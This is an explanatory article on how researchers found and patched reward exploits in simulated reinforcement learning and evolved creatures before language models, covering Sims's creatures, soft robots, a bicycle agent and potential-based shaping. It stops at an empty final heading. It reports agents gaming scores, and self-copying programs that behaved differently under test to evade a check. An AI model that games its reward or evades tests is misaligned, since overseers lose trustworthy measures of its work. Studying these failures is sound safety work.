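# How researchers found and patched exploits in game-playing and simulated reinforcement learning before language models

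## What an exploit is, and what people can change when they find one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a number meant to measure how well it is doing. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go, chess and video games, and to control robots. Between the 1990s and about 2020, researchers who trained programs in games and simulated worlds often found that a program had raised its number without doing the task as intended, by exploiting a software bug, unrealistic physics or a badly chosen scoring rule. They then either changed something and trained again, or published the oddity without fixing it.

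### Agents, environments and rewards

The program being trained is the agent, and the game or simulated world it acts in is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen or the angles of a robot's joints, and chooses an action. The environment then advances one step and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) built a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, where an episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out. A training run is one continuous period of training from a given starting point, and it may contain anywhere from hundreds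 to millions of episodes.

The reward often differs from the goal. In the StarCraft battles, the goal is to win as often as possible, but a win or loss gives the algorithm only one piece of information per episode, which can be too little to learn from. By default, the benchmark therefore also gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for victory. Extra points for intermediate progress are called shaping rewards.

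In evolutionary search, a computer scores many versions of a design or control program with a fitness function, then copies the best ones with small random changes to make the next generation. If a flaw lets a version score well without doing the task, its descendants will spread through the population. Fitness plays roughly the same role as an episode's total reward in reinforcement learning, as shown in a table of equivalent terms in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021).

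### Exploits and the flaws behind them

An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward through a flaw in the environment or the reward, against the designers' intent. A patch is a change people make to remove it. The wider term is specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designers wanted. For language models, the usual name is reward hacking, which Dario Amodei and colleagues had already treated as a general safety problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They noted that a bug is a bug only to the designer. The learning algorithm has no access to the designer's intent, so it treats a memory error that yields points like any other source of points.

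This makes "exploit" a judgement about intent, and people can disagree about it. Krakovna and colleagues place two surprising solutions at opposite ends of a spectrum from good to bad. At the good end, the Go program AlphaGo played a move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that astonished experts and helped it win the game. At the bad end, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues concede that no objective test separates the good surprises from the bad ones.

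The flaws come in three kinds. The simplest is a software bug in a game or in the emulator that runs it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a bug in NERO, a video game in which simulated robots evolved while people played. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the commercial game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

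A simulation's physics can be inaccurate even when the code runs exactly as its programmers wrote it. William Punch, working with physicists, used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The search put every atom at the same point in space, which the model did not rule out.

A score can also fail to measure the goal when the software and the physics both work correctly. Some enemy units in StarCraft II have shields that regenerate when the units aren't under attack. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna, Lu and colleagues (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026) that agents rewarded for damage learned to stop attacking, let the shields recover and then damage them again, even though they could have killed the units. Regeneration is a normal rule of the game, so the fault was in the reward, which gave points for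 damage when the goal was to win.

### One turn of the cycle, with numbers

The standard warning about exploits has long been a cleaning robot. In a footnote to their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), Russell and Norvig remarked that an agent scored on the dirt it cleans up might bring in more dirt every morning. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives a later version, in which a robot vacuum punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. An invented example of the same kind shows how such behaviour arises.

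Suppose a simulated robot is in a room with a bin and ten toys on the floor, and each episode lasts 200 steps. The designers want the toys in the bin. They give the robot one point each time its gripper closes on a toy, because it must pick up a toy before putting it away. Fetching a toy and putting it in the bin takes about 20 steps, so a robot that cleans perfectly can put away all ten in one episode and earn ten points.

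At first the robot moves at random. After 1,000 episodes it averages two points and puts one toy in the bin, and after 5,000 it averages eight points and puts away seven. Then in some episode it happens to drop a toy and pick it up again, which takes two steps and earns a point. The algorithm makes that sequence more likely. By episode 10,000 the robot walks four steps to the nearest toy and spends the other 196 picking it up and dropping it, which earns 98 points and leaves the bin empty. The reward curve, the graph of average reward over training, rises most steeply when the robot stops cleaning.

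Somebody now watches a recording and sees the problem. To confirm the diagnosis, they can use a check that Knox and colleagues recommend. They compare the reward for the episode with the bad behaviour to the reward for the same episode, changed as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the worse episode earns more, the reward very likely contains a loophole. Here a robot that repeats the trick earns 98 points, while one that cleans the whole room earns ten.

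The designers change the reward so that the robot earns a point when a toy lands in the bin, rather than when it picks one up, and start a second training run. This time the robot drops a toy in the bin, lifts it out and drops it again. So they give the bin a lid that closes over whatever has gone in, and train a third time. Now, as far as anyone has noticed, the robot has to put ten toys in the bin to earn ten points. In this exploit-and-patch cycle, designers train the robot, notice an exploit, diagnose it, patch it, then train again and look for the next one.

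### Why somebody has to look

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning robot in a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one containing a bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it, and its reward came from a sensor that counted the cells that did not look dirty. After 500 episodes of 40 steps each, the trained agent reached a sensor reading of 23 out of a possible 24 but delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then penalized covering dirt and ending an episode while still carrying it, and added recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. Its sensor reading was again 23, so the reading did not distinguish the agent that cleaned from the one that hid the dirt. Osei used a single fixed layout, so the experiment shows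 that the effect occurs but not how often.

Experienced teams have misread a rising reward curve too. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments "the rewards were going up" and the team took this for progress. Then they looked at the behaviour and found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in combat program took over the units and fought rather well.

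Watching videos of a policy can miss problems that are not visible. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Of 67 trained policies for a humanoid body, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. On simple robot-arm tasks, the raters' judgments of success agreed well with the benchmark score (a correlation of 0.78). On tasks in which a robot assists a patient, the correlation fell to 0.36, probably because success there depends on factors such as contact force, which a video does not show. One policy that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. It therefore makes sense to keep a second measurement that plays no part in training, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*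 (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the reward. For the toy robot, counting the toys in the bin would have revealed the exploit immediately.

### Four places to patch

People can often patch the same exploit in more than one place. Samvelyan's team dealt with the runaway StarCraft agents by changing the environment so that the built-in program no longer stepped in. Dharna and colleagues observe that the team could instead have changed the reward to penalise the agents for leaving. People can also change the test protocol, or the training method and its data.

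Changing the reward is usually the quickest repair and often takes only a few lines of code, but the new rule may have a loophole of its own or work only with the designers' current learning algorithm. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts to write a reward for a very simple grid world where a creature has to drink before it can eat. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward differed significantly from what the expert wanted, and 68% of the experts had fitted the reward too closely to their own choice of algorithm or settings. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up reward over a whole episode. The invented toy robot goes wrong in the same way, because a point may well be fair for one pick-up but not for each of 98 pick-ups of the same toy. Trial and error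 is still the normal method. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward that way.

A change to the environment alters the rules, physics or code of the simulated world, and can make an exploit impossible. But agents from before and after the patch have faced different tasks, so their scores can't be compared, and the patch leaves other bugs in place. Changing a shared benchmark's reward also prevents comparison, which is why Samvelyan and colleagues urge everyone to keep the default reward. Finding another bug after a patch can be discouraging, as it was in the carbon project. The physicists patched their model so that atoms could not share a point, but when the search ran again, the new low-energy results broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

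The test protocol is the set of conditions under which researchers measure what an agent has learned. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test worlds, scores each agent on a performance function that the agent never observes during training. A better test of this kind reveals an exploit but doesn't change the reward that produced it. If researchers also use the test result to decide which variants survive, agents can exploit the test too.

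Charles Ofria ran into that problem while studying self-copying programs under high mutation rates, a case that Lehman and colleagues also report. To stop the programs from evolving faster replication, Ofria tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some passed each test and replicated faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

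People can also leave the reward and the environment alone and change how the agent learns, or what it learns from, for instance by adding demonstrations or more human judgements. The flaw remains, however, so the protection lasts only as long as the new data or settings stay in place. In an earlier version of Osei's cleaning experiment, the demonstrations were stored in the same memory as the agent's ordinary experience. New experience gradually overwrote them, and the agent's performance fell back towards its unpatched level. Adding data can also make performance worse for a while. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent trained to water tomatoes, using a reward learned from people's preferences between pairs of episodes. True performance dropped and recovered as new preferences came in. After 1,800 preferences, the learned reward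 gave points for entering any square with a tomato on it, watered or not, and the agent stayed on one square.

Readers can compare historical cases by asking who noticed the exploit, what they changed, whether the exploit came back, and where they wrote the change down. Published papers often omit the information needed to answer these questions. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars in detail and found that only one fully described its reward and the basic settings of its task, such as what ends an episode. They had to write to the authors about the other nine.

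## Evolved creatures that cheated simulated physics, 1994 to 2013

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published animated creatures whose bodies and control systems both came from an evolutionary search. Each body was a few rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small network of computing elements drove the joints. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims's web page about the project, lists the tasks as swimming, walking, jumping, following and competing for a green cube. The page also points to a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

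A typical population held 300 creatures. The computer simulated each one for about ten seconds of virtual time, kept the fittest fifth, and replaced the rest with mutated or recombined copies of the survivors. Sims usually ran this for 50 to 100 generations and then looked at the most successful creatures.

### Falling instead of walking

For walking, fitness was a creature's average speed over the ground. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like motions. According to Lehman and colleagues, they instead became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Taller creatures travelled further when they fell. When a pole topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves horizontally by half the pole's length, so a ten-metre pole covers five metres without moving a joint.

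Sims patched this exploit by adding a settling period. Before scoring began, the simulator ran with no muscle forces and no ground friction until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable height. Frictionless ground can only push upwards, so the centre of mass dropped straight down and the creature entered the scored period with no sideways speed from its fall. A body with a broad base might still have stayed upright during settling and toppled later, but the walkers Sims published shuffled, hobbled, crawled and hopped.

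The swimming score had a similar weakness, because a creature could push off once and coast. Sims gave more weight to speeds late in the test, so a creature had to keep swimming to score well.

The settling period stopped rewarding falls in the walking task, but falling remained useful in other tasks. When Sims made pairs of creatures compete for the cube, some evolved to be extremely tall and won by toppling onto it before their opponents arrived.

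### How a simulator can create energy

In the water, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot forward at unrealistic speeds. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's integrator, the rule that turns forces into motion. Because a simulator cannot follow motion continuously, it calculates the forces at one instant, works out where everything will be one short time step later, and repeats. Sims first used Euler's method, the simplest such rule, which assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant throughout each step.

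A 1-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre shows the problem. If you pull the weight 1 metre from its resting point and let go, its energy should stay at 0.5 joules forever, assuming no friction. In a simulation with a time step of 0.1 seconds, Euler's method adds 0.1 times the old velocity to the position at each step, and subtracts 0.1 times the old position from the velocity.

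In the first step the old velocity is zero, so the weight stays at 1 metre, while its velocity becomes −0.1 metres per second. The energy, half the square of the position plus half the square of the velocity, is now 0.505 joules. After the second step the weight is at 0.99 metres and moving at −0.2 metres per second, and the energy is 0.510 joules. The energy grows by exactly 1% at every step, although nothing has pushed the weight. After ten simulated seconds the weight has 2.7 times the energy it started with.

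In general, the energy grows at each step by a factor of 1 + (*hω*)², where *h* is the time step and *ω* is the square root of stiffness divided by mass, which measures how fast the weight oscillates. The fault can therefore go unnoticed in ordinary motion. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the weight gains only about 10% in ten seconds, and in simulated water the drag would easily hide that. A weight that oscillates ten times as fast gains 1% per step, so over the same thousand steps its energy grows about 21,000-fold. Small body parts have little mass and can move back and forth quickly, so they were well suited to gaining energy this way.

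By the time Sims described the system in print, it used a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg integrator, which samples the forces at several points within each step, estimates its own error, and shortens the step when the error is too large. Even with a fixed step, this kind of method is much more accurate. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, applied to the slow weight with a step of 0.1 seconds, loses about one part in 72 million of the energy per step.

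The jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. In other runs, creatures grew paddles and moved by hitting their own bodies with them, which worked because the simulation did not conserve momentum correctly.

Arithmetic alone can cause errors of this sort. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier, a case that Lehman and colleagues also describe. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The solutions produced forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as a very gentle landing.

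### Sims's account in 1994 and the account in 2018

Sims's 1994 technical paper agrees with the collection that Lehman and colleagues published 24 years later, but has much less detail. Sims explains that the settling period can be necessary to stop creatures from gaining speed by falling over. He warns only in general terms that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any physics bug that leaks energy, even rounding errors. He adds that this is a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though perhaps not the most practical one. He does not mention the twitching swimmers or the collision that launched the jumpers.

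The 1994 paper describes the repaired simulator, with its better integrator, and doesn't mention Euler's method. The earlier history comes from the 2018 collection, which Sims co-authored, so it is a first-hand account, though published 24 years later. According to the collection, Sims patched the exploits and realistic ways of moving then evolved, but it doesn't explain what he changed in the collision code. The 1994 simulator shortens a time step when two parts would otherwise overlap too deeply. That rule may have been the repair or may have been there from the start.

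Sims's repairs applied only to his own program, so later researchers who built or bought other simulators had to find the faults in those. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* (2001), Taylor and Massey evolved swimmers and crawlers with MathEngine, an off-the-shelf physics engine, and discussed the pitfalls of using such engines for this work.

### Soft robots that vibrated across the floor

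In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), nearly twenty years after Sims's work, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved robots made of soft cubic cells. In the standard set-up, a robot could have up to 1,000 cells of four materials. Two were muscles that swelled and shrank in opposite phases, and the other two were passive, one soft and one stiff. Fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. Each condition had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with 30 robots per generation. That made roughly a million simulations, so simulation speed mattered a great deal.

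According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator saved time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine pushed the cells back out, and the upward force made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

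*Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2012) describes the simulator, VoxCad. VoxCad also uses Euler steps, but it updates each cell's momentum first and then uses the new momentum to move the cell. With this order and the same step of 0.1 seconds, the energy of the weight on the spring stays within about 5% of its starting value however long the simulation runs. The free energy therefore probably came from the floor rather than the integrator.

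Hiller and Lipson had made the floor only as stiff as the cell touching it, because a harder floor would have required shorter time steps. They acknowledged that this allows "significant floor penetration in some cases" but judged the overall behaviour appropriate. A robot selected for speed can gain energy from this penetration. With a time step of a thousandth of a second, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second can be a millimetre below the surface before the program detects contact. The floor then pushes back like a compressed spring, although no work went into compressing it. The energy in a spring grows with the square of the compression, so doubling the time step can add up to four times as much energy.

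The two accounts of the time step do not quite match. In the 2012 paper, it depends on the stiffness of the bonds between cells and on the cells' masses, but not on the number of cells. Cheney's team may have used a modified version, or the later account may be simplified. Small robots may instead have been more likely to contain no stiff material, and under the published rule a bond 100 times softer allows a step ten times as long.

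Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed how the time step was calculated so that cells penetrated the ground less. The new time step addressed the fault directly, the damping removed energy that the fault might still supply, and the size limit excluded the bodies that had exploited it. Lehman and colleagues say the changes were meant to give more realistic results, but do not report testing each one alone, so it is unclear which were needed.

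*Unshackling Evolution* mentions neither the exploit nor the repairs, but it lists a gait called Jitter, in which a robot bounces its back end up and down to move forward. Jitter evolved only in runs where the score penalised a robot for its cells, its muscles or the connections between cells. Cheney and colleagues treat it as an ordinary gait, and it may well be one, but a video would not show whether the energy came from the robot's muscles or from the floor. They archived their source code and every evolved robot, so somebody could check.

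### First patches that failed

In work published in 2008, Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most results were reasonable, with creatures about 15 centimetres tall jumping about 7 centimetres. But the search occasionally produced a tall, motionless tower, which scored well because its centre of gravity was already high when the test began.

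Krcah then changed the score to measure how far from the ground the block that started lowest got, so a tower that stood still would score nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as well as before, but when Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

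Sims had described a safer score in 1994, the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If the program rechecks which part is lowest at every moment, a somersault gains almost nothing, because the head is near the ground when the foot is in the air. Krcah's score instead tracked the block that was lowest at the start. This ruled out the towers but still measured the height of only one block, whereas a jump requires the whole body to leave the ground. Lehman and colleagues do not report a third score.

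Charles Ofria patched his experiment with self-copying programs three times, and only the third patch worked. The first patch tested mutants in isolation to detect fast copying, but the programs passed by halting when they received the test's fixed inputs. The second gave the test random inputs, but copying speeds still rose.

The randomised test failed because a mutant program had to pass it only once, while its descendants benefited from faster copying in every generation. A program that performed a speed-raising task half the time had an even chance of surviving the test. As a hypothetical example, if such a mutation gave a program 50% more offspring per generation than its parent's type, and the test deleted half of the mutants, then after two generations the mutant line would have 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125 times as many members as an ordinary line of the same initial size. It would keep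 growing until further mutations brought new tests.

Ofria's third patch stopped both exploits by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent. A program could no longer behave one way under test and another way afterwards, because the system measured the same copying that produced its offspring. Luck in a single trial could also no longer protect a whole lineage.

### When a patch holds

William Punch's team worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, hoping to find a new structure resembling a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The search stacked every atom on one point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team replied by asking why the physics model had not caught the case. The physicists gave up after one failed patch.

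A well-tested model can fail this way because people test it on arrangements they consider plausible. The Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy between two atoms, is *A*e^(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶, where *r* is the distance between them. It works well at normal distances, but as *r* approaches zero, the first term levels off at *A* while the second falls without limit, so the formula gives two atoms in the same place infinitely low energy. Lehman and colleagues do not say which model the physicists used, but a search for the lowest energy can exploit errors in any model outside its tested range. Forbidding one impossible arrangement leaves the others available. A more promising repair would have confined the search to arrangements for which the physicists trusted their model, or checked each result against a second, more accurate calculation.

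Patches in these cases tended to hold when they removed the source of the undeserved score. Sims's better integrator removed the free energy for every twitching body, including those that had not evolved yet. A rule against fast twitching would have been easier to write, but it would have left the energy available to slower or less obvious movements. Krcah's second score and the carbon patch each blocked the exploit just seen, and the search found another way to use the same flaw.

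The evidence for this pattern is thin. It consists of a few stories that researchers told about their own work, often years later, and saying a patch "held" means only that nobody reported that it later failed. The cause of an exploit is also easier to identify after a patch has failed. Krcah could reasonably have believed that the problem with the first score was that it rewarded standing still.

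Removing the cause can also require much more computation. Halving a simulator's time step roughly doubles the computing time, and Cheney's team needed about a million simulations for each experimental condition. Raising the minimum size of a robot added almost no computation. A patch like this can be a sensible choice if somebody keeps watching the robots, since the next exploit may again look like a sudden improvement in the score.

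## Agents that circled for points: the bicycle, the football robot and the racing boat

Like the imaginary robot that kept picking up the same toy, some real agents have learned to earn a small bonus over and over. Three well-known cases are a simulated bicycle, a football robot and a boat in a video game. In each case, the fault was in the reward, not the physics. A theorem from 1999 provides a general patch for the bicycle and the football robot. The boat, from 2016, is a harder case because its points were the game's own score.

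### The bicycle

Jette Randløv was a doctoral student in Preben Alstrøm's group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. Randløv (1998) described the first stage of the work in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article about teaching a computer to ride a bicycle. In this stage, the agent only had to stay upright. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which made the equations simpler but the riding harder. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight.

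The only feedback was a punishment for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven metres. Randløv stopped training an agent once it could balance for 1,000 seconds, which took about 500 falls on average.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm added a destination in the second stage. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards it and did not punish the agent for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They recognised that their reward function encouraged this, in a passage Klassen (2016) quotes in lecture slides on reward shaping.

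Suppose the agent earned one point for each metre it moved towards a goal one kilometre away, and lost none for moving away. A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 35 metres would get 70 metres closer to the goal during half of each lap, so it would earn 70 points per lap of 220 metres. A bicycle that rode straight to the goal would earn 1,000 points, and then the episode would end. The circling bicycle would pass that total after a little more than 14 laps, or 3.1 kilometres, and could keep earning points.

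But until then, riding straight earns about three times as much per metre. The agent's lack of skill may therefore have mattered as well as the loophole, because an agent that had only just learned to balance could collect points from a steady turn without learning how to come out of it.

Later writers have changed the story in small ways. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes small circles and an infinite reward, while course slides from Brown University (2024) attribute the circling to an extra reward for balancing. These accounts, like Klassen's, leave out the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm used next.

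*The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2003) reported that, with the repair, Randløv and Alstrøm's agent needed 1,700 episodes to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. Even then, its policies still tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, covering about seven kilometres to reach a point one kilometre away. Randløv and Alstrøm described the combined problem as solved, which is fair if the test is whether the bicycle arrives.

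Martin compared the bicycle agent with a rival method that did much better. The rival method's shaping reward fell as the bicycle leaned further and as it pointed further from the goal, so a circling bicycle lost points for part of every lap. The new agent fell 40 to 60 times, completed one long ride, and from then on rode almost straight to the goal.

The reward alone doesn't explain the success, because Martin had also changed the learning algorithm and used a much simpler policy, a weighted sum of a few measurements. When Martin chose the weights at random, about one policy in 200 reached the goal consistently, and more than half of those took a path within 1% of the best reported length. So a few hundred random guesses could find a good policy, provided that the policy was simple enough.

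### The football robot

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, discussed a football robot with a similar fault, which they credited to David Andre and Astro Teller. The robot was rewarded for touching the ball, so it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

The reward for touching the ball was a shaping reward, meant to help a robot that would hardly ever score by chance. But if a goal were worth 10 points and a touch 0.1, a robot that touched the ball five times a second would earn the equivalent of a goal every 20 seconds.

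If a designer made each touch worth less, a robot could recover some of the lost reward by learning to vibrate faster, and a reward that was too small would no longer help the robot find the ball. The Brown University slides describe a similar balancing of rewards as a possible fix for the bicycle, though tricky in practice.

### A bonus that cancels around every loop

The bicycle earned points for approaching the goal and lost none for retreating, and the robot could leave the ball and touch it again for a fresh reward. Ng and colleagues showed how to charge for the way back. The designer gives every state of the world a number, its potential, which is usually higher the closer that state is to success. The agent gains points when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses them when it moves to a lower one. The exact rule is

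F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and Φ (phi) is the function that assigns the potentials. F is the shaping reward, which the designer adds to R, the task's own reward. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards matter. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 points now. With γ = 1 there is no discounting.

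Consider an episode of three steps, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards are

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The same cancellation works for an episode of any length T, and the total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

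Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum because the middle terms cancel. If the designer gives every final state a potential of zero, the first term is zero when the episode ends, and the agent's total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the first term towards zero, as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits.

The total shaping reward depends only on where the agent started. From a given starting state, it therefore changes every policy's expected score by the same amount, so the best policy without the shaping reward is still the best with it. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, because they fall short of the best by the same amount as before.

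Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing more about the environment, adding any other form of shaping reward may make a worse policy optimal.

Suppose an agent steps back and forth between two spots, 10 metres and 9 metres from a goal. If it earns 1 point for approaching and 0 for retreating, it earns 1 point per loop. If it is instead rewarded by the change in potential, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, the step forward earns −9 − (−10) = 1 and the step back earns −10 − (−9) = −1, so the loop earns 0 points.

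With γ = 0.99, the step forward earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09 points, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90. Together they add up to 0.19 points, or 1.09 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.199 after discounting the second step, so the loop again seems to give a net gain.

However, an agent that loops forever collects only 10 points of shaping reward in total, because each repetition comes later and is discounted more. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects the same 10 points, plus the reward for arriving. The table shows the discounted totals for both agents if they start 10 metres away, move one metre per step and receive 1 point on reaching the goal.

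| Shaping reward, with γ = 0.99 | Walks straight to the goal | Loops forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for approaching, 0 for retreating | 10.5 | 50.3 |
| Potential-based | 10.9 | 10.0 |

Like Sims's better integrator, potential-based shaping removes the source of the free points, so the designer doesn't need to know which loops an agent might find. For the football robot, a designer could assign a higher potential to states where the robot has the ball. The robot would gain points when it reached the ball and lose them when it moved away, so vibrating would earn it nothing extra over a whole episode.

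Designers have also used simpler rules against the same exploit. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moved between panoramic street photographs and had to get within 100 metres of a destination. Researchers gave it early rewards within 200 metres, and reaching a photograph taken 150 metres away earned half as much as arriving. To stop the agent from repeatedly collecting these rewards near the goal, they rewarded each photograph only once, and only if the agent was getting closer.

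This limited how much an agent could earn by looping, but the agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer route. The researchers excluded this extra reward from their measurements by reporting only the rewards for reaching the destination. A potential-based reward would have removed the longer route's advantage in training too.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how other researchers have since extended the theorem. Potentials can now depend on the agent's action as well as the state, or change over time. A method from 2015 lets a designer remove the loophole from a faulty bonus while keeping the idea behind it. The method takes any extra reward the designer chooses, works out how much of it an agent could expect to collect from each state, and uses that amount as the potential.

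### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem is about which policy is best, but an agent in training has not found that policy yet. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the agent's first estimates of how good each action is. Good initial estimates should save time, but the agent has to correct bad ones through experience.

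The ideal potential is therefore the score the best policy would earn from each state. A designer who knew those scores would have little need to train an agent, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates in their experiments. In one grid, the agent lost a point for each step and moved in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate how many steps remained, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

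Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much the guarantee helps in practice. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the only opening in a wall or a line of deadly lava. It could see only a small area around itself and had no memory. An episode lasted at most 324 steps, and each condition had ten training runs of three million steps.

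When agents got a bonus for approaching the goal and no penalty for retreating, none of 20 runs learned either task, and the trained agents went in loops in almost every test. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned about 2 points in the long run, while reaching the goal earned less than 1. When the researchers put the same straight-line distance into potential-based form, 17 of 20 runs ended with a success rate of at least 10%. The patch stopped the bonus from ruining training, but 19 of 20 runs reached that success rate with no bonus at all.

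Straight-line distance can lead an agent up to a wall, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a potential based on the length of the shortest open path. In the lava task, with the wider of two fields of view, the average success rate over training was 84% with path length, 56% with no shaping and 45% with straight-line distance.

Shaping also made the agent die more often early in training. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava also had a potential of 0 because it ended the episode. So halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned about 0.5 points, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards for dying and for reaching the goal are equal, so dying is never the best policy, but a new agent has not learned that. With the straight-line potential, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with about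 22% without shaping.

Some agents circled even with an exact potential. In the wall task with the narrower view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten runs without shaping did. In the failed runs, agents collected 2.5 to 2.8 raw points in episodes that ran out of time, but only about 2.1 in episodes that reached the goal. The 0.19 raw points per loop in the example above arise the same way.

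That seemed to explain the loops, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a constant to the potential so that the agent lost points for standing still instead of gaining them. Two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown, and ten runs per condition are too few to show whether the constant helped.

Potentials may also make rewards easier to tune. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared them with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. But the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to changes in scale, so designers spent less effort finding the right size for each one.

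### The racing boat

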